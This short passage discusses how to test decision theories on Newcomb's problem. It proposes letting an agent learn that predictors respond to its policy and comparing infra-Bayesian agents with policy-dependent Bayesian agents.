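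Newcomb's problem will provide little evidence on whether an alternative to expected utility is needed as long as designers write the predictor's formula into the agent. A better experiment would place the agent among predictors it knows nothing about and let it learn from experience that they respond to its policy. A fair test would then compare an infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses also allow the world to depend on its policy, but nobody has yet run that comparison.
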